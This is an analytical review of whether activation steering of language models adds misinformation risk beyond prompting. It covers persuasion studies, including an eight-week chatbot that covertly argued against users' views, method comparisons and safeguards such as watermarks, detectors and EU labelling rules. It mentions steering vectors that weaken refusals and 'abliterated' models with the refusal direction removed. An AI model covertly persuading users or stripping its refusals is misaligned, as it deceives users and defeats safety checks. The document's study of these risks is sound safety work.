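Attitude changes fade. In the 2025 project, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the 2026 project after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

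The 2026 project also measured actual donations. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

This is the best evidence that AI-written text can change what people do, although the stakes were small and most people already approve of the cause. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, because earlier work had found that giving people more information changes their political actions less than their attitudes. A method that increases belief may therefore have little effect on behaviour, as the conspiracy experiments also suggest.

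### Persuasion in everyday use

All these experiments paid people to have a persuasive conversation or read a persuasive text. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a chatbot for ordinary use and recruited 3,160 US voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's version subtly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

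This moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. It moved a more sensitive three-question scale by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation, held at the end with people who had used the ordinary chatbot, moved support by 21 percentage points and the scale by 0.36 standard deviations.

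The hidden arguments were rare. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. This explains only part of the gap, however. Among people who received the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

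Users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their views did not change more. This does not directly test the illusory truth effect, which concerns repetition of the same statement, but it provides no evidence that small persuasive effects accumulate.

Even with this cautious approach, users of the persuasive version were slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

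In a smaller test within the same study, which is closer to slanted text, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Hidden slant can therefore shift opinions when someone asks about the subject. This matters for a steered chatbot because its vector can affect every answer. However, the study used instructions instead of steering, and outsiders could more easily detect a slant across many subjects.

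### Which of these can steering control?

Steering works best on emotion and tone, but the evidence that these affect belief is the weakest. People can clearly recognize fear or joy in a steered text, and warmth makes a chatbot more likeable. In the political experiments, however, strategies based on values and personal connection were less persuasive than facts. Human persuaders who used stories or careful listening were also no more effective than those who used information. Emotion might still make people pay attention to a false post or share it, but these experiments did not measure either effect.

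There is much better evidence that the number of claims affects whether readers believe a text, but steering controls that number less well. In tests by Adarsh and colleagues, steering reduced the evidence in an answer more often than it increased it. FLAS could add numerical details on request, but they were not always believable. A hallucination vector is more worrying because readers rarely notice false claims. Researchers would need to test whether the invented details support one consistent argument.

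Readers probably have to be able to follow an argument before it can persuade them, but no experiment here suggests that making readable text more coherent makes it more convincing. Better steering methods may therefore help a deceiver mainly by preventing the loss of coherence that steering causes.

An operator who runs a steered chatbot can hold long conversations, as Kirk and colleagues did for a month, and might get the larger effects seen in dialogue. Steering can also adjust the tone of published articles, but it doesn't let the operator answer readers' doubts.

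## What does steering add to prompting and fine-tuning?

Prompting already gives a writer of misinformation most of the control that steering offers, usually with less damage to the text and much less work. Steering lets the writer adjust the strength of an effect more finely and sometimes produces a stronger one. So the fourth premise of the misinformation argument, that steering offers something prompting and fine-tuning do not, is true, but the known advantages are small.

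### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a technique is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Suppose a prankster wants to pin up a false notice about the library closing. He can type one himself in two minutes, or ask a chatbot for one in a few seconds. If he steers a model to make the notice sound a little warmer, the marginal risk of steering is only the harm that comes from the extra warmth. It does not include the harm of the false notice itself, because he could have written that anyway. In general,

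marginal risk = harm with all tools, including steering − harm with all tools except steering

People can use steering and prompting together, so steering could do worse than prompting in every direct test and still add something to a prompted model. When Braun and colleagues steered summaries, combining the two methods gave the best balance of control and quality. On the other hand, a deceiver who finds that steering makes the text worse can turn the steering off.

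### How 23 methods compare

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* contains the broadest comparison so far. It introduces SteerScope, a set of 15 measurements, and applies it to 23 methods on the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Two of the methods use prompting and two use fine-tuning. One measurement covers how strongly the answers express a chosen concept, and eleven cover side effects, such as losses of relevance, fluency, knowledge and mathematical skill. The other three cover performance in other languages and dependence on training data.

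The researchers combine the eleven side effects into one number by dividing each loss by the length of its scale and taking the average:

damage = (1/11) × Σ (score before − score after) / range

For example, a fall in fluency from 1.8 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 2 counts as 0.1, and so does a fall in maths accuracy from 60% to 50%. The sign is reversed for measures on which a lower score is better, such as social bias.

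No steering method expressed concepts more strongly than the main form of prompting without also doing more damage. The best steering method was prompt steering replacement, Heyman and Vandeputte's method for imitating a prompt's effect on a model's activations. At its best setting, it raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with a damage score of 0.12.

The table shows some of the results behind this conclusion, from a test with 50 concepts and English questions. Each figure is a change from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2, and a negative loss is an improvement.

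| Method | 2B: concept gained | 2B: relevance lost | 2B: fluency lost | 9B: concept gained | 9B: relevance lost | 9B: fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Prompt steering replacement | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
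| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Prompt steering replacement expressed concepts more strongly than the prompt written for each concept, and its gain on the combined AxBench-style score was larger on both models (0.95 against 0.84, and 1.18 against 1.03). But it learns from that same prompt, so anyone who builds it already has a prompt that achieves most of the gain. On the larger model, a blunter prompt, the fixed sentence that tells the model to bring in the concept even if it makes no sense, produced the strongest expression of all, though the answers often strayed from the question.

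Fine-tuning with LoRA did worse than the written prompt overall, gaining 0.80 on the combined score in the smaller model and 0.69 in the larger one. But it learned from only 72 example answers per concept, and someone with thousands could expect better results. Fine-tuning can also teach a model new facts, which steering does poorly.

### A deceiver's idea of damage

SteerScope's damage score fits an honest developer's priorities, since both a loss of truthfulness and a greater willingness to answer harmful requests count as damage. A deceiver might not mind either change, and would care little whether the model can still do maths.

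The researchers checked whether the result depends on counting all eleven side effects equally, though they did not test a deceiver's priorities. They drew a million random sets of weights and, for each, looked for a method with both more effect and less damage than prompting. When every set of weights was equally likely, they found none in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger one. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few side effects, as a deceiver's might, the figures fell to 89% and 92%. Under most weightings, then, no method beat prompting on both effect and damage, but some priorities do favour steering.

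SteerScope's task also differs from writing misinformation. The model has to answer an ordinary question while bringing in a concept that may have nothing to do with it, so some loss of relevance is almost unavoidable. Someone who wants a slanted article about a tax would choose a slant that fits the subject. The answers were also limited to 128 tokens, and the concepts were mostly topics and features of text, not falsehoods.

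Both models are small and date from 2024, and an LLM judge scored the outputs for concept, relevance and fluency. SteerScope may also underrate FLAS, because the researchers trained FLAS on 500 concepts, far fewer than it needed to outperform prompting in Jin and colleagues' tests. The comparison is good evidence that steering has no general advantage over prompting, but a well-trained method could still do better on a particular task.

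### Writing in other languages

Influence campaigns often target people who speak a different language from the operators. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described operators who prompted ChatGPT in Russian, mostly for posts in English, and told it to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. One operator also generated posts in German. Steering would help such a campaign only if its effect carried over from one language to another.

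SteerScope tests this by building each method in English and then asking questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the gain in these languages divided by the gain in English:

retention = average gain in the four other languages / gain in English

On the smaller model, FLAS raised the combined score by 0.615 in English and by 0.262 in the other languages, so it retained 43% of its English gain, while prompting kept its full effect.

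| Method | Retention, 2B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Prompt steering replacement | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| HyperSteer | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Not all steering methods have this weakness. On the larger model, prompt steering replacement kept as much of its effect as prompting did, and difference of means came close. FLAS also kept most of its concept gain on that model, with a fall from 1.15 to 1.01. Most of its overall loss came from answers that strayed from the question, as the relevance loss rose from 0.41 to 0.71.

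An operator running a campaign in several languages would therefore have to test each vector in each language, and perhaps collect new examples in the languages where it fails. With prompting, the operator can write the instruction in Russian and ask for output in German. The figures for other languages are less certain than the English ones, because the human ratings that support the LLM judge come from AxBench, not from this test.

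### What each method costs

Most steering methods need example texts. SteerScope gave each method 144 labelled texts per concept, half of which showed the concept. At that rate, steering towards ten tones would take 1,440 texts, whereas prompting for them might take ten sentences. The extra effort isn't a real barrier, because a language model can write the examples, as one did for SteerScope.

Steering also loses more effectiveness when examples are scarce. With 24 examples per concept, prompt steering replacement gained 0.91 on the larger model's combined score and FLAS gained 0.17, compared with 1.06 for prompting, which uses no examples. Difference of means keeps a larger share of its effect, but that effect is small even with more examples.

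Steering slows a model only slightly. Xu and colleagues measured this with EasySteer, running a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor. When they processed many requests together and steered every layer, the model produced 12% fewer tokens per second for short answers and 6% fewer for long ones. With three vectors at every layer, it ran 9% slower than normal on long answers.

The three approaches also ask for different skills and access.

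| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation for a new property | A written instruction | Example texts and a training run | Usually example texts, then a search for the layer and strength |
| Skill | Ordinary writing | Some programming, or a provider's service | Some programming, or a toolkit |
| Models it works on | Open and closed | Open, and some closed ones through the provider | Open, or the developer's own |
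| Adjusting the strength | New wording | Usually more training | A change to one number |

Outsiders can steer only open-weight models. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the most persuasive model was Claude Opus 4.6, which users can prompt but not steer. The gain from steering an open-weight model would first have to make up for whatever the operator loses by not using a stronger closed model.

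### A dial for strength

The clearest practical advantage of steering is that an operator can set its strength as a number, for example by raising α from 0.5 to 0.6. There is no obvious way to word a prompt so that the text comes out 20% angrier. The experiments on emotion and on product reviews showed this smooth control. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* also concludes that steering is still useful because it can produce strong effects that operators can adjust.

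Adjustable steering strength would be most useful to a deceiver when the degree of a property matters more than its presence, as in fake reviews with a natural mix of ratings. But a prompt can also ask for a three-star review, so adjusting the strength helps only when the differences are too fine to put into words. There is no evidence that readers respond to differences that fine.

The useful range of steering strengths can also be narrow. In *AI Steerability 360*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of a method that increases a small Qwen model's attention to its instructions. The model followed instructions better up to a point, but beyond that both its instruction-following and the quality of its answers declined.

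A vector can also replace a long instruction. If someone puts 400 tokens of instructions before every request for a 100-token post, the model has to process at least 500 tokens per post, instead of 100 with a vector. The vector reduces processing time proportionally less than it reduces the token count, because a model processes instructions much faster than it generates text, and the software that runs the model can often store the processed instructions and reuse them.

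### States that no prompt can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered model almost always has internal activations that no prompt could have produced. This result seems to favour steering, but it may not settle the question.

The proof relies on the number of possible prompts being finite. Suppose a language has three words and a prompt can have one or two words. There are then 3 + 9 = 12 prompts, so at a given layer the last word can have at most 12 different activations. These are isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a vector to one of them will almost certainly give an activation that no prompt produces. A real model has many more possible prompts, but the number is still finite.

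To make this exact, Mishra and colleagues take a steered activation r + v and the activation r′ that some other prompt produces, and consider the squared distance between them as a function of the model's weights Θ:

g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

The vector v also depends on the weights, because researchers usually make it from the model's own activations. For common transformer designs, g equals its Taylor series near every point, so it is zero either for all weights or for almost none. The researchers show that for any two different prompts, g is nonzero for at least one choice of weights, so it must be zero for almost none. When a model starts from random weights, the probability that g is zero is therefore zero. Earlier work by other researchers showed that ordinary training does not change this.

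One could still choose v so that r + v equals r′, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the two would almost certainly differ again at the next token.

They also searched for matching prompts in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. This search recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When they instead took the nearest available token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as if there had been no steering.

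But the result concerns exact activations, and a deceiver only cares about the text. Suppose steering gives the next word a probability of 62%, and some prompt gives it 61.9%. The activations differ, but the model will usually write the same word. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close a prompt can come, and they found prompts that led to similar behaviour through quite different activations. A model that can copy text will also write almost any passage included in its prompt. The proof therefore does not identify any text that only steering can produce.

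Steering an open-weight model into writing falsehoods does not show that users of a closed chatbot could get the same behaviour with a clever prompt. Mishra and colleagues recommend that safety tests report results from steering and prompting separately.

### Who can steer a model

Steering used to require changes to the code that runs a model, but toolkits have removed much of that work. EasySteer is free and open source, and includes ready-made vectors for eight areas, including truthfulness, sentiment, personality and style. It also has a web page where people can make vectors, test them and chat with the steered model. IBM's AI Steerability 360 is a library that lets people combine methods that act on prompts, weights, activations and the choice of output tokens. In one test, Miehling and colleagues combined a method that strengthens attention to the prompt with one that searches among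 possible outputs, and the combination balanced truthful and informative answers better than either method alone.

Steering is also feasible for large models. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3.1 70B on one machine with four workstation graphics processors. A company, a university group or a state agency could easily afford such a machine. The tests used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show that steering a model of this size produces good articles.

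These tools make steering available to many more people, but they don't make it better than prompting. The same people can also prompt the model, usually with the same software.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering can weaken trained refusals in six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. How much this adds depends on whether refusals were stopping anyone, and real campaigns provide some evidence on that.

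### What influence operations have used

In October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which reports the incident, describes a much larger effort behind the campaign, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. The staff also used Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own machines.

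The refusal did little to hinder the campaign, since the operators had other tools, but the campaign had little success for other reasons. OpenAI found videos with no more than four views and memes with no more than 108, and the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

In another case from the same report, an operator linked to Rybar, a Russian network, used one prompt to generate seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different accounts. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the text.

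If every view is a different reader and steering raises the share who believe a tweet from 10% to 12%, the earlier formula gives about one extra believer on the small account and 3,000 on the large one. Moving the unsteered tweet from the small account to the large one adds about 15,000, so an operator would do better to look for a bigger audience first.

Other operations made equally simple requests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT for short comments and cartoons about electricity prices, data centres and tariffs. One group asked for comments in bulk, with a length limit and a casual tone. Most of the posts got little or no response. The Russian campaign from August 2026 promoted a supposed research institute with a serious-looking website. OpenAI sampled 36 of its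 articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere on the internet, which was cheaper than using a language model to write long, convincing articles.

The cases from 2025 are similar. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) reports English-language posts about the South China Sea from accounts that probably belonged to a Chinese operation. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that a Russian operation also used other companies' AI tools to make YouTube videos. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) describes a wider pattern of groups adding AI to their existing tools instead of building new workflows around it.

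In the cases described here, the operators used prompts, and OpenAI reports no steering. This is weak evidence that nobody steers, because OpenAI mainly sees what people do with its own service, where users cannot edit activations. Its reports would look much the same if the operators were also steering a model elsewhere. Steering is more plausible with the locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, whose operators have all the access it requires. But they have little obvious reason to use it as long as a prompt gives them the short posts they want.

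## Which safeguards apply to steered text?

Most safeguards have to be applied by whoever runs the model. A company can restrict access to its model, filter the answers and mark them as AI-generated, but someone who steers an open-weight model on their own computer can skip these steps. The fifth premise of the misinformation argument, that safeguards do not cancel the gain from steering, is therefore largely true of private operators. It is weaker for hosted chatbots and for accidental misinformation, where the operator has reasons to cooperate.

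| Safeguard | What it acts on | Does it need the writer's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed access to activations | The model | No, but it covers only hosted models |
| Output filters | The text, before the user receives it | Only if the writer runs the model |
| Testing before release | The decision to publish the weights | No |
| Watermarks | The choice of words | Only if the writer runs the model |
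| AI-text detectors | The published text | No |
| Legal duties to label | The published text | Yes, under threat of a fine |
| Platform moderation | Posts and accounts | No |

### Hosted models

Closed access stops outsiders from steering a hosted model, but they can switch to an open-weight one. The hosting company can also run a classifier that checks each answer and blocks harmful ones. Because the classifier checks only the finished text, it can work whether a prompt or a vector produced the answer. Morise recommends safeguards of this kind because someone could reverse a safety vector. These classifiers could also catch some side effects of a company's own steering, but a private operator can leave them out.

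Filters are also poorly suited to plausible falsehoods, since a filter that sees only the library's closure notice cannot tell whether it is true.

### Testing before an open release

Developers cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so they should test the model before release. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests on a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. For risks that involve malicious users, the testers also examined "abliterated" copies, which no longer refuse requests. People usually make such copies by finding a direction for refusal in the activations and removing it from the weights. This method is related to steering but changes the model permanently, so the tests cover part of what a hostile operator could do.

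One test simulated an attacker who ran an information operation in several languages and had small or moderate amounts of training text. The testers prompted language models to write social media biographies, posts and short articles in the style of real examples, but could not produce text that evaded common free detectors.

This is only modest evidence that detectors work. Xu and colleagues do not name the detectors, give the number of texts, or report how often the detectors flagged human writing. A detector that flagged everything would have given the same result. The testers also prompted the models instead of steering them, and steering could make text easier or harder to detect.

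A separate test found that the released models rarely repeated known false narratives or took sides on disputed territories. This suggests that they are unlikely to spread misinformation by accident, but it does not show what they would write for someone trying to produce falsehoods.

Even a thorough test might not lead a developer to withhold a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) discusses limits beyond which a model's risk would be unacceptable. It treats misinformation differently from weapons because misinformation arises from a model's basic abilities, and this may not justify stopping a release. The risk also depends on the setting, since an invented fact is harmless in a novel but may do a lot of harm in legal work or on social media.

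Their case study covers unintentional misinformation. They suggest, among other things, checking a model's calibration, meaning whether answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. They warn that calibration can fail in conditions unlike those in training. Steering may create such conditions, so a good result for the original model might not apply to a steered one.

### Watermarks

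Watermarking, which the researchers behind Diffusion-LM suggested as a remedy for misuse, hides a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves at each step, and the software adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens. Someone with the key can then count the green tokens. If g of n tokens are green, the evidence for a watermark is

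z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

which measures how far the count is above the half expected by chance. For 130 green tokens out of 200, z is 4.2, and unmarked text would reach that count less than once in 10,000 times. For 26 out of 40, the same proportion, z is only 1.9, and about 4% of unmarked texts would do as well. Watermarks are therefore much less reliable for the short posts that many influence operations publish.

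This kind of watermark does not conflict with steering, because steering changes activations inside the model and the watermark changes the token scores computed from them. However, the watermark has little effect when the model is almost certain of the next token. Suppose the bonus is 2, which multiplies the odds of green tokens by e², or about 7.4. If green and red tokens are equally likely, the bonus raises the probability of a green one from 50% to 88%. If strong steering has made one red token 99.9% likely, the bonus raises the probability of a green one only from 0.1% to 0.7%. Rewriting the text with another model can also remove the watermark.

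The larger problem is that a private operator can switch the watermark off. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), the first draft of the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content addressed this by suggesting that developers of open-weight models build the mark into the weights during training. In its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026), the human rights organisation WITNESS urged the drafters to keep this measure. A mark in the weights would be harder to switch off, but further training could weaken it. Steering might weaken it too, since steering changes the activations that the weights act on.

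According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, the European Commission has found no single marking technique that meets the standards in EU law, so providers need to combine several. One option is metadata, which is information stored with a file. IPTC's *EU AI transparency code of practice June 2026* reports that companies signing the final code must prohibit users from deliberately removing it. But copying the words into a post doesn't carry the metadata over.

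Mondaq's *Code of practice on transparency of AI generated content* explains that, under a draft of the code, providers could keep records of their text outputs and check suspicious text against them where metadata and watermarks are unreliable. Providers would have no such records of text generated by a model running on a private computer.

### Detecting AI-written text

AI-text detectors look for patterns that language models tend to leave, so they work without a watermark or the writer's cooperation. Many measure perplexity, which is low when text is predictable and tends to be lower in AI-written text than in human writing. Steering often raises perplexity, which could help a text pass as human. But strong steering also makes text repetitive, which can lower perplexity again and is easy for readers to notice.

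Even a low rate of false flags matters when people write most of the posts. Suppose a platform scans 10,000 posts, of which 500 are AI-written. Its detector catches 90% of the AI-written posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It then flags 450 AI-written posts and 190 human ones, so people wrote about 30% of the posts it flags. If the platform removed every flagged post, it would take down posts by many real users.

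Steering may also be detectable when someone uses it to write many texts, because the texts may resemble one another. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two open models towards four faults: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and unfaithfulness to a source document. They measured similarity by how much a set of answers could be compressed, since repeated phrases compress well. In seven of the eight combinations of model and fault, stronger steering made the answers more alike. A platform that compared posts might notice this even if each post looked normal, although an operator could reduce the similarity by steering less or varying the prompts.

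Detectors of this kind don't show whether a text is true. They would flag an accurate notice written by a chatbot but not a false one written by a person.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes two main duties for AI-written text. Providers of systems that generate text must add a machine-readable mark to the output and give people a way to check for it. Organisations that use AI to inform the public about matters of public interest must label the text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain both duties, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

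Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force a few days earlier postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (Goodwin, 2026) explains that it did not change the substance of the transparency duties. The amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, and that deadline has now passed.

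What the rules require depends on who runs the model and why.

| Who | What these rules require |
|---|---|
| A person who posts steered text as a hobby | Nothing |
| A company or campaign group that publishes steered articles on public matters | A label, unless a person has checked the facts and someone takes editorial responsibility |
| A company that offers a steered chatbot | A notice that users are talking to an AI, and machine-readable marks |
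| A developer who releases only a model's weights | Nothing, though the Commission encourages marking |
| A platform that carries other people's posts | Nothing, though the Commission encourages it to preserve marks |

The exemption for hobbyists covers any use that is both personal and non-professional. The European Commission's examples include deepfakes that individuals post on social media. The prankster who writes a false library notice with a steered model therefore has no duty to label it, though other laws may still apply.

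If a political consultancy posted the same notice to embarrass the town council, it would have to label the text, because public services count as a matter of public interest. It could not honestly claim the exception for human review, because that review must include a fact check. But readers would learn from the label only that an AI wrote the notice, and they could still believe that the library was closed.

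An organisation that adapts a system and puts it into service under its own name can also count as its provider, and must then also mark the output. The Commission gives further training as an example of such a change. Adding a steering vector might also count as such a change, especially if the organisation merges a transport map into the weights.

Changing the tone of existing text can also create a duty to mark it. A system that only corrects grammar is exempt, but one that changes a text's style and meaning is not. Steering a model to turn a calm article into an angry one would probably require marking.

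Operators outside the EU have to follow the labelling rule if they expect their text to reach readers in the EU. The rule therefore formally covers many foreign influence operations, with fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. To fine anyone, authorities first have to find out who is responsible, and people who run fake accounts are unlikely to label their posts. The rule also does not cover private correspondence or small, closed messaging groups, where false claims can still spread.

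### Platforms and political adverts

The AI Act does not make platforms responsible for labelling their users' text, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation. The European Commission notes that machine-readable marks can help these platforms find AI-generated posts. Text from a private steered model would usually have no such mark.

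Platforms can still act on other evidence, such as many accounts posting together. They can remove accounts, as they did with the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, without knowing whether a person, a prompt or a steering vector produced the text.

Separate EU rules, in force since October 2025, require political adverts to name their sponsor. The rules apply to steered text like any other text, and they help readers judge the source. They do little about posts from fake accounts that pose as ordinary people giving their own opinions.

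### Reading activations to catch false text

The activations that make steering possible can also help detect false text. Beaglehole and colleagues had a model read a text, trained classifiers on its activations at every layer, and combined their outputs into one prediction. On HaluEval, a collection of correct and made-up answers, the method was right 93.8% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When asked to judge the answers, GPT-4o was right 65.2% of the time and the same Llama model 60.0%.

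The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on about 12,000 labelled examples from the same collection. A simpler classifier using a single layer reached 92.8%, so most of the gain seems to come from combining activations with labelled examples. On another set of texts, FAVA, the combined method scored 68.4% and GPT-4o scored 66.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Labelling every text as free of hallucinations would have scored about 54%.

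One model can read text that another model wrote, so a newspaper or a platform could use this method on a stranger's article without access to the stranger's model. But the reading model has no information about recent events such as last week's council meeting, so it has little basis for rejecting a false account of what the council decided. A company with a steered chatbot should probably check its answers with an unsteered copy of the model, because steering changes the activations that the classifier reads.

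### Training detectors on steered text

Training a detector of hallucination or sycophancy requires many examples of bad answers, but well-trained models produce few of them. Deshpande and colleagues tested whether steering could supply the missing examples. They made each steering vector from 128 pairs of texts and used it to generate faulty answers. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to distinguish these from good answers, and tested it on real, unsteered answers.

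For three of the four faults, the best steered data produced a better detector than data from prompting. This somewhat overstates steering's advantage, because the researchers compared the best of 28 settings with a single set of prompted data. Most settings did worse than prompting. Steering every layer produced a better detector than prompting in 19 of 28 runs for unfaithfulness, 8 for sycophancy, 2 for hallucination and none for toxicity. With 24 more runs that steered one layer towards unfaithfulness, the total was 41 of 136.

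Detectors trained on text from the settings that produced the most obvious faults tended to be worse. Good training data also had to be coherent and varied, and the researchers suggest choosing settings by a score that combines coherence, variety and how obvious the faults are.

The detectors were not necessarily strong, either. When used to detect unfaithfulness, one common steering method reached an AUC of about 0.70, where guessing would give 0.5. Such a detector could help a company find answers to check by hand, but it would make many mistakes if it blocked answers automatically. The tests also do not show whether the detectors would recognise faulty text from a steered model.

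### Should researchers publish steering methods?

Deshpande and colleagues release their code but withhold the steered answers, to leave "a compute barrier and audit trail for reproduction". The barrier is low, since they needed only a few hundred examples to make and tune each vector and ran everything on ordinary professional graphics cards. Someone who repeats the work on their own computer also leaves little trace. Other researchers who want to train a detector have to generate the same kind of text themselves.

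Publishing steering methods has clear benefits for safety. Researchers tested methods that others had published and found that perplexity misses contradictions and that some vectors have the opposite of their intended effect. Beaglehole and colleagues published code that can both detect concepts and steer towards them, so withholding it would also have made monitoring harder. Keeping the simplest methods secret would achieve little, because anyone who knows how to average and subtract activations can make a vector.

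The case for withholding is stronger for finished products, such as a ready-made vector that disables refusals or a large collection of convincing false articles. Releasing them saves a deceiver work and adds little to a paper that already explains the method. Researchers can describe the material, report their measurements, and share the material itself on request with people who build detectors.

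Trained networks such as FLAS are harder to judge because one download lets an operator steer a model towards almost any concept they can describe. Developers could test such a network before release, as the Apertus team did with its models, by asking it for deceptive concepts and comparing the results with what prompting already achieves.
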